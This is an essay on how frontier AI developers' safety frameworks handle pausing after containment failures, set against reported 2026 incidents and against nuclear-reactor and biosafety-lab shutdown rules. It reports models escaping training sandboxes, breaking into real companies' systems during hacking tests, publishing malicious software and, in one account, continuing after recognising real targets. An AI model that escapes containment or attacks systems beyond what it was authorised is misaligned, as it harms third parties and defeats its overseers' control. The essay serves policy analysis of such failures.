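The September escape is evidence both for and against the proposal. The run had a safety case, and the model escaped anyway. But the safety case did provide a reason to stop afterwards that didn't depend on how much damage the model had done.

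Another limit is that the proposal covers only RL training, not internal use or release. OpenAI also doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The three people who would approve a run all work for the company that wants to do the training. A developer in a hurry can always write some argument that its run is safe, so the proposal shifts the burden of proof only if someone is willing and able to reject a bad argument. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that more people could refuse.

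He would also count a blocked escape attempt as an incident. In September the agent tried to contact outside search engines and then the chatbot directly, and the network blocked each attempt before the agent found the gap. Such a rule could have stopped the run while the model was still contained. It could also stop many other runs, since RL gives a model many chances to try things that don't work. A developer would have to decide which blocked attempts were serious enough to halt training.

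## Anthropic's pause commitment, its rewriting and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI still had its halt clause when its models got out in July 2026, although it mostly acted outside that clause. Anthropic had made an earlier and broader promise to stop, but withdrew it in February 2026. Its models' first break-in came in April, and in July the company stopped some of its work despite having withdrawn the promise.

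### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

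The trigger was a model's capability, and one on the original list, autonomous replication and adaptation, bears directly on containment. It is the ability of a model to copy itself to other machines and keep running there without human help. At first, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards if a model had this ability. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which called only for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 protection.

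Another early promise lapsed in 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change, though readers had to find it in a marked-up PDF. A rule to pause before the next level works poorly unless someone has defined that level in advance. OpenAI had the same problem with its unwritten standard for Critical models.

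### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its reasoning also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in force when the company disclosed its breaches. The policy argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

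The company therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic was also finding it hard to tell whether its models had reached a threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future models and asked instead for a strong argument that a model was safe. A critic could say that Anthropic changed the rule just as it was about to apply. That may be true, and a defender may also be right that nobody should tie a halt to something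 nobody can measure.

The argument about rivals is a weak reason to reject a short pause to repair a faulty test, so Anthropic could have kept a commitment to such pauses when it gave up its broader one.

In place of the old promise, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models would pose similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. This requirement makes it harder to continue on those grounds but doesn't force the company to stop.

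### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in less than five months. Its remaining duties to delay, set out in an appendix on competitors, apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the change, and even greater acceleration seems likely.

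Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
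| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until Anthropic matches their overall safeguards |
| A rival is close and has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No required delay |

The last row is the most likely, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every developer adopted the same appendix, two close rivals with weak safeguards could each continue because of the other. Once both had strong safeguards, each would have to keep up with the other. The rule could preserve good practice across an industry, but only a company far ahead of the rest would have to adopt that practice first.

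Even that company would soon be free to resume. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and regards a lead of less than three months as insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, it would have to delay for at most about one month.

In other cases, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It added a statement to this effect in April, in version 3.1, after readers asked for clearer wording, and explained that it had always been free to pause. Any company can pause without a policy. A promise to seriously consider pausing commits Anthropic to slightly more, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept that promise.

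By November 2026, whether Anthropic had a highly capable model had become a practical question. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock-market listing. It also cites CASRAI, a research-administration organisation, as finding that by 10 November Anthropic had revised its share-sale filing, replacing a statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development with one that it "has met" it. Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary reviewed by an editor, so this is thin evidence for an important change.

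METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes the change plausible. The blog TechTrenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The threshold is a doubling, so the range extends well below and well above it. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. But if Anthropic has now declared the threshold met, whether it must delay depends only on its position relative to rivals.

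### The critics and the reply

Two February headlines reflect the general reaction, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said the new rule meant that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The text in force is looser. Even if no rival has released a comparable model, a leader's duty lapses unless Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

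Zvi Mowshowitz, in his thezvi post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose whether to keep its word. But he argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second thezvi post on the rewrite, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change it at any time.

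Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, says that making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. He may well be right that the promise was unwise, but that doesn't answer the complaint that people relied on it. Anyone who joined or defended the company because it had promised to stop was relying on that wording, and an ambitious goal would have given them less reason to do either.

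### The breaches and what Anthropic stopped

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of hacking ability, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The breaches happened because a testing partner had left a connection open. Whether or not this set-up error counts as a containment failure, the models reached computers that nobody had authorised them to attack.

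Anthropic had stopped external tests of hacking ability on 23 July, a week before the disclosure and two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The dates suggest that OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, though they don't prove it. The halt was narrow and well aimed, since it covered the kind of work in which containment had failed.

Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reporting that it had also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with accompanying tools and simulated computers, on which a model practises. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause had begun by about 10 August and was already under way when Anthropic gave its mid-August assurance that its most capable models would not require a pause. The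 two are consistent, because pausing some environments is a much smaller step than pausing a model, but the public heard the assurance before it learned of the pause.

How much Anthropic needed to stop depended on what had gone wrong. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects to a company letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi, Anthropic later walked the letter back. If misconfiguration were the whole explanation, checking the partner's tests might have been enough. The RL pause suggests that Anthropic was worried about more than the partner's mistake. But training environments can be misconfigured too, so the pause doesn't show that the company had privately concluded its models were misaligned.

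### Whether the policy required any of this

It almost certainly did not. Version 3.4 has no clause that ties a halt to a model's escape. The appendix on competitors applies only to highly capable models, and in July Anthropic had not declared that it had such a model.

The closest entry in the policy's table concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. A model that breaks into a stranger's server during a hacking test may not fit, because it was doing roughly what the testers had asked, but on the wrong computers. Even if it does fit, the entry commits Anthropic only to describing, in its Risk Reports, its models' tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

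The policy does require Anthropic to track and report any noteworthy deviation from the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report, generally in the next report. A misconfigured test could count as a deviation, but readers might not learn of it until months later, and the tests could continue in the meantime.

The 2023 promise would probably not have required the summer's halts either, because it too depended on capability levels. A model's break-ins at three organisations might have counted as evidence that it had reached a higher level, and Anthropic would then have had to supply stronger safeguards or pause. The rewrite removed this indirect link between an escape and a halt. Neither version required a halt simply because a model had escaped, and neither contains a rule that Anthropic broke in July.

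Like OpenAI in its two-week pause, Anthropic stopped the affected work after an escape, on its own judgement. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise. But the text did little to help anyone predict what Anthropic would do, because stopping nothing would have been equally consistent with the words "strongly consider".

### The delayed model

Anthropic's next halt, for a different kind of reason, postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei explained on 30 November that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" and that there was no credible concern that one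 had occurred.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests that systems that had triggered no alarm still needed many repairs. This is a reason for developers to look for such issues before an escape happens. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself decides when to restart.

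Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. TechTrenches reports that the release hold covers some newer models and will last until the company improves its classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November. The delays to pretraining and internal use matter more for the risk of an escape than the hold on releases does.

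### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting any new model that "advances the frontier" help to improve its successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

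The wait limits how quickly AI models can be used to build their successors. If each frontier model helps to build the next but must first go unused for 14 days, there can be at most about 26 such steps in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. At the pace of late 2026, the 14-day wait has little effect. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's advantage over it. The limit would begin to matter if the gap between models shrank to a few weeks.

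A fixed wait could also give the company time to notice a problem with a new model before that model influences its successor. But the wait doesn't contain the new model, since Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research, and a model could escape during that work. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and that Amodei did not say who would verify the 14-day wait or whether anyone would publish a record of the model's use. The objection is fair, because the rule specifies only a number of days and an exemption.

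### Whether outsiders can check a private delay

TechTrenches makes a similar objection to the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A company could announce a pause that never happened, or give a respectable reason for a run that was late anyway.

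There is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay outright. The company also disclosed it in its share-sale filing, which TechTrenches dates to 26 October and describes in the same terms as NDTV. Anthropic had therefore put the delay on record before November, in a document that could expose it to legal action if the claim was false. For this reason, TechTrenches accepts that the company did move something.

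The filing is much weaker evidence of the reason for the pause. Large training runs are often late, and a company waiting for chips or data might describe the wait as caution. The stated purpose in October was to prevent theft, and in November improving alignment was added. That may only be because the first document was a list of risks for investors and the second was an essay about safety.

TechTrenches also finds the timing suspicious, because Anthropic keeps issuing warnings close to product launches and financing events. The essay came 11 days after the shares began trading, and they rose about 7% that morning. But a company that releases models every couple of months and has just gone public will find it hard to publish anything far from a launch or a financing event. TechTrenches says that it can't prove anyone chose the dates, and that index funds had to buy the shares on the same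 day.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post, called Archimedes, raises a doubt that is harder to resolve. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on their later training anyway. The delay would then be real but would hardly slow the company's work. Even a confirmed start date in January wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how the company used its chips in the meantime. If it moved them to RL on existing models, capabilities kept rising during the delay.

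Other commenters think a fake pause would be too risky. Jacob Young expects that an employee would expose it, and Afterimage thinks Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for so small a gain. Anthropic has a channel for anonymous reports, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. But the channel is for breaches of the policy, and faking a delay that the policy didn't require would not obviously be a breach, so an employee who knew would probably have to go to the press.

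An outside evaluator could settle most of this. A developer could give the evaluator its training schedule before the planned start date, and the evaluator could later confirm when the run began and what the chips did in the meantime. Anthropic has had embedded evaluators since the autumn, but thezvi thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI are protecting their intellectual property by not giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

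METR's review of Anthropic's pace shows what such access can achieve. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. He accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those are good reasons to hide how Anthropic speeds up its research, but not to hide the date it starts a training run, since Amodei has already published the month.

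The objection is weaker against a halt that follows an escape. When a model breaks into another company, the victim may know the date as well as the developer does, and anyone can ask what the developer was still running the next day. If the developer delays work when nobody outside could have expected it, outsiders have no date to ask about.

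## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: halt clauses and breaches in outside tests

Models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests of hacking ability in 2026. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI developers, ran the tests, and an error in its set-up had left the models connected to the internet. Neither Google nor Meta announced that it had stopped any training or testing in response, and neither company's safety framework required it to stop.

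### Google DeepMind's conditions for continuing

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, centers on critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The levels cover hacking, manipulation, AI research and help with weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the highest AI research level, for example, if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

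An alert threshold lies slightly below each level. When a model reaches it, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. The company will usually apply safeguards, but it may move the threshold instead if the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable.

The closest thing to a halt clause in this version (3.1, dated 17 April 2026) is a list of conditions for continuing. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind needs safeguards such as refusals and account monitoring only to release it outside Google. It needs security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to develop the model further as well. This implies that the company should stop developing a model whose weights it can't protect from thieves or from the model copying itself out. But it can count its security as adequate if it matches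 that of other models of similar ability, so if every developer guarded its weights equally badly, none would have to stop. For releases, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify the people in it.

In September 2025, the previous version of the framework extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown or control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). Version 3.1 covers such models under a tracked capability level, a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

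Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own staff's more dangerous uses of the model, such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. But it does not require these safeguards before continuing development. It could therefore keep training a model that might evade its overseers while limiting the model's use, even though OpenAI's September escape happened during training.

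### What became of Meta's "Stop"

Meta's February 2025 framework prescribed stopping as the only response to a model at its Critical level. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on 7 April 2026, records the changes in an appendix.

| Risk level | Response in February 2025 | Response in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
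| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta has kept part of the duty to stop. A model is now Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce that risk. Meta may continue developing such a model only if it has finished its risk assessments and has put in place safeguards shown to reduce the risk to moderate. This is a reasonably strong condition, since a plan for safeguards would not satisfy it. However, the table summarising the rule requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer.

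Meta also lowered the threshold for most ratings. A model used to have to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it was the essential factor, but now it usually only has to be a material one. More models should therefore be rated High or Critical, but the response to those ratings is milder. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description fits the thresholds and the new reporting duties, but it fits the response at Critical less well.

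Meta writes that the limits on access needed to secure a Critical model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model. If applied in full, these limits would halt development even if the table allowed it. But Meta promises them only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could relax them if they cost too much.

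The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him or her, assign the risk level. One part of the framework lets either of them approve a model for deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

Under one of its triggers, Meta provisionally rates a model High if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta then won't deploy the model until it has taken harder tests. A model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would reach that score if all the challenges were equally difficult and the attempts independent. The rule also covers use by Meta's own staff, which Meta counts as deployment, but it doesn't stop training.

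Meta's framework requires nothing comparable after an escape. It lists "loss of ability to contain AI" as an emerging risk, with examples such as a model stealing its own weights, but Meta considers the methods for testing this risk too immature to support a threshold. The framework does require Meta to update its published safety report on a model promptly if circumstances, such as involvement in a major incident, materially change its risk assessment.

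### xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among twelve developers that have published a framework. By signing the Seoul commitments of 2024, xAI also made a conditional promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, under thresholds that it sets itself. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that in September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but this did not commit xAI to anything. The article does not list xAI among the developers whose models got out in Irregular's tests. This is weak evidence that no xAI model did, since Google's breaches stayed out of the news for four months.

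### Gemini's three break-ins

In May 2026 Irregular gave Gemini, Google's family of models, a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a piece of data. The target was a fictional company, but *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it had the same name as a real one. In one of three cases, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system. In the other two, it searched the web for the target's name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them.

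Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases. It had treated the sites as part of its test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), and Sabin writes that it stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that it reportedly took no information.

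Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is hard to accept, because Gemini was already inside real companies' systems when it stopped. Stopping probably limited the damage and is a good sign about the model, but containment had failed by then.

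Google said it had informed the three companies and the authorities, and had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. It did not announce a halt to its tests, training or releases.

Google's framework didn't call for a halt. Guessing passwords and using leaked credentials are basic techniques, so the breaches were little evidence that Gemini had reached the critical level for hacking, and nobody reported that its weights had leaked. The framework also lets Google skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A test by a firm like Irregular could qualify. The exemption makes sense if the worry is that outsiders will misuse the model, but it doesn't protect against mistakes by trustworthy testers.

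### The Meta breach and the delayed Muse model

Meta disclosed its breach on 5 August. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta had not publicly confirmed either detail when the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1649* recorded the breach. If Mann's account is right, Meta's model went further than Gemini did.

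Meta said it was investigating and would publish a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. It did not announce a halt or any change to its own procedures in that statement. Irregular said no problems remained open and that it was preparing a white paper on how to contain models during hacking tests.

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is some evidence that a company can restrain itself without a new law. But delaying a launch doesn't necessarily interrupt training or testing, and the August breach happened during testing.

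### When people leave the door open

Irregular said that the Meta incident "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* similarly distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the July breach, in which an OpenAI agent got online by exploiting an unknown flaw. It isn't obvious that a breach made possible by people's configuration errors should count as a failure to contain the model.

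The main reason to call it a containment failure is that the companies Gemini entered were no safer than if the developer itself had been at fault, rather than a contractor. Containment also includes setting the barriers up competently. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took this view in a letter to Meta, treating Irregular's mistake as a reason to question Meta's own "sandboxing and containment architecture". That seems right, since the developer chooses the tester and decides what safeguards to require.

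Set-up errors may also account for most of the risk. Suppose testers leave a connection open in 1 run in 200, and a model can break out of a properly closed environment in 1 run in 10,000. In 10,000 runs, the model would have a way out in about 51, 50 of them because of the testers' errors. A trigger that ignored set-up errors would miss 98% of the cases.

One argument against halting is that a breach through an open connection is weak evidence of a model's ability to escape. Gemini reached the internet without defeating any barrier, and a much weaker model could have done the same. If a trigger is meant to catch models that can defeat their containment, these breaches are false alarms. Having to halt after every testing mistake might also lead developers to choose simpler tests and learn less about what their models can do. A source told Gold that testers sometimes allow limited internet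 access to imitate real threats, and that the growing complexity of tests leaves room for mistakes.

It may be unclear what the model was supposed to be kept from. Irregular said that the internet access was unintended, but a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically allow some access. If each side assumed that the other had set the limits, there was no agreed boundary to check. This is a containment failure in the ordinary sense, but a rule based on the developer's intent might not cover it.

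A test environment left open also shows what a model does once it gets out. Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies, whereas ETV Bharat reports that Claude did not. The tasks and targets probably differed, so this is a poor way to rank the models, but it is evidence about their alignment even though escaping required no skill.

If a halt clause covers set-up errors, it is triggered when a model reaches a system it should not have. The developer then stops the tests that share the faulty set-up until somebody has checked it, but can continue training. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests in July was of this kind. Such a rule, applied to all of Irregular's clients, could have prevented some of the later breaches, since Anthropic's incidents went back to April and Gemini's to May. But somebody would have had to notice the first breach, and Irregular didn't notify the developers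 until late July.

If a set-up error doesn't require a halt, Google and Meta had no reason to stop work. Under that rule, though, a developer has to establish the cause of a breach before it knows whether to stop. That can take weeks, and the developer will usually prefer to find a misconfiguration, especially one it can blame on a contractor.

A workable rule could require a halt after a breach and base its extent on the cause. The developer would first stop the affected tests, because nobody can be sure in the first hours how the model got out. If the cause was an open connection, testing could resume once somebody independent had confirmed the repair. If the model found its own way out, or carried on after recognising that its target was real, the developer would also stop work on the model. Under that rule, Google DeepMind would probably have had to interrupt some tests for a few days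 after Gemini's break-ins. Meta would have had to find out why its model had reportedly changed another company's systems before continuing to use it.

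## How nuclear reactors and high-containment laboratories handle the same trigger

A rule requires US nuclear power plants to stop work when containment fails, no matter who caused the failure. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs had no rule this exact in 2014, when a federal agency closed some of its laboratories after two accidents in them.

### The reactor containment rule

A reactor's containment is the sealed structure around it, built to hold in radioactive material if the barriers inside fail. The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a federal regulation, requires every plant's licence to include technical specifications. Some of these, called limiting conditions for operation, set the minimum performance required of safety equipment while the plant runs. If a plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, its operator must shut the reactor down or take whatever other steps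 the specifications permit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and publishes model specifications, which bind a plant only once they are in its licence. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, the containment rule is four words long: "Containment shall be OPERABLE." If it isn't, the operator must:

1. restore it within 1 hour;
2. failing that, bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours and to cold shutdown within 36.

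Both of the longer time limits start when the first hour ends, so the operator has 7 hours in all to reach hot standby and 37 to reach cold shutdown. In hot standby, the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, but the cooling water is still about 350°F (177°C) or hotter. In cold shutdown, the water is about 200°F (93°C) or cooler, so it would not flash into steam if a pipe broke. The containment rule no longer applies at that point.

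An operator can follow this rule without a debate because it specifies what counts as failure, how long the failure may last and what state the plant must reach. Equipment is operable if it can perform its safety function and the power, cooling and instruments it needs also work. The time limit starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the condition, even if the cause is not yet known. In OpenAI's September escape, by contrast, staff had acknowledged the alert but were confused about whether someone should have stopped the run.

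Operators could get around such a rule by not looking for faults, so the specifications require regular tests. A failed or missed test counts as a failure to meet the condition, although an operator who misses a test but expects the equipment to pass gets at least a day to do it. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to treat a sandbox as faulty if nobody had recently tried to break out of it.

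The specifications also cover situations their drafters did not foresee. If no listed action fits, the operator must begin shutting down the reactor within an hour and reach the same end states within 7 and 37 hours. An AI developer, by contrast, is free to continue when its framework does not cover a situation.

Operators have longer to repair less serious faults:

| Fault | Time for repair before a shutdown must begin |
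|---|---|
| Containment as a whole is not operable | 1 hour |
| The air inside containment is too hot | 8 hours |
| An air lock has failed, beyond a single faulty door or interlock | 24 hours |
| One of two systems that spray water to cool the containment has failed | 72 hours |
| One of two systems that mix hydrogen into the air has failed | 30 days |

A plant can adopt a programme that calculates the limit for an air lock or a spray system from the plant's current level of risk. The model specifications don't include this option for containment as a whole.

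The limits are short so that an accident is very unlikely while the operator makes repairs. A filing with the NRC gives this reason for the four-hour limit on one plant's secondary containment. If, for illustration, an accident that needs the containment happens once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of one in any hour is about 1 in 90 million.

Operators sometimes begin a shutdown before a deadline passes. Three Mile Island Alert's *Beaver Valley Inoperable MSIV* reproduces a report from the Beaver Valley plant, where staff found a fault in a steam valve on the evening of 11 November 2024. The fault violated two limiting conditions, one of them on containment valves. The staff saw that they would miss the deadlines, so they began the required shutdown and notified the NRC.

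### What the regulator does

The NRC does not order each shutdown, and an operator that repairs its containment can usually restart without the NRC's permission. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains that a plant needs that permission only if it has exceeded a safety limit. These limits keep quantities such as the pressure in the cooling system within the bounds needed to protect the physical barriers.

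The regulator matters more before the trigger is met than after. A nuclear plant can't change its specifications without the NRC's consent, so it can't relax the containment rule when following it becomes expensive. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta both softened their duties to stop work, and neither needed outside approval.

Nuclear regulation also has a reputation for excess, which the NRC itself partly accepts. When the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing in July, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". This is a fair warning against copying nuclear rules wholesale. But the announcement lists no change to the technical specifications, and the containment rule is one of the less burdensome parts of the system, since it restricts an operator only when something breaks.

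A better objection is that stopping a reactor is itself risky. The NRC's *Issue 59* compares shutting down a plant that has degraded safety equipment with letting it run. The shutdown might interrupt the flow of feedwater, which carries away the reactor's heat, just when the backup equipment is not fully working. But a plant that keeps running may also lose its feedwater, which the analysis estimates would happen 0.58 times a year. At that rate, a plant that runs for three more days during repairs has about a 0.5% chance of losing feedwater. On this measure, shutting down is safer only if it is less likely than that to cause the loss.

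AI developers have much less reason to worry that stopping will create a new hazard. Unlike a shut-down reactor, a model that is producing no output doesn't need cooling pumps to stay harmless, so a developer can usually stop a run safely in seconds. A halt still costs money and delays work, but the developer seldom has to weigh one physical danger against another.

### The laboratory accidents of 2014

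American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), from BSL-1 for microbes that rarely cause disease to BSL-4 for the most dangerous. On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, prepared extracts from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The laboratory then sent samples to three BSL-2 laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax and whose staff were not wearing adequate protection, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. On 13 June, someone saw anthrax growing on a plate that should have been sterile.

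That didn't prove the samples were live, because the plate had received only 10 minutes of the treatment meant to kill the bacteria, while the samples had received 24 hours. But the CDC "could not rule out" that it had put staff at risk, so it acted. Safety+Health's *CDC stops shipping biological materials; closes 2 labs after incidents* reports that the laboratory had been closed since 16 June, that the error potentially exposed as many as 84 workers, and that none fell ill. OpenAI also acted before it was sure of Astra's rating, but it paused only part of the work.

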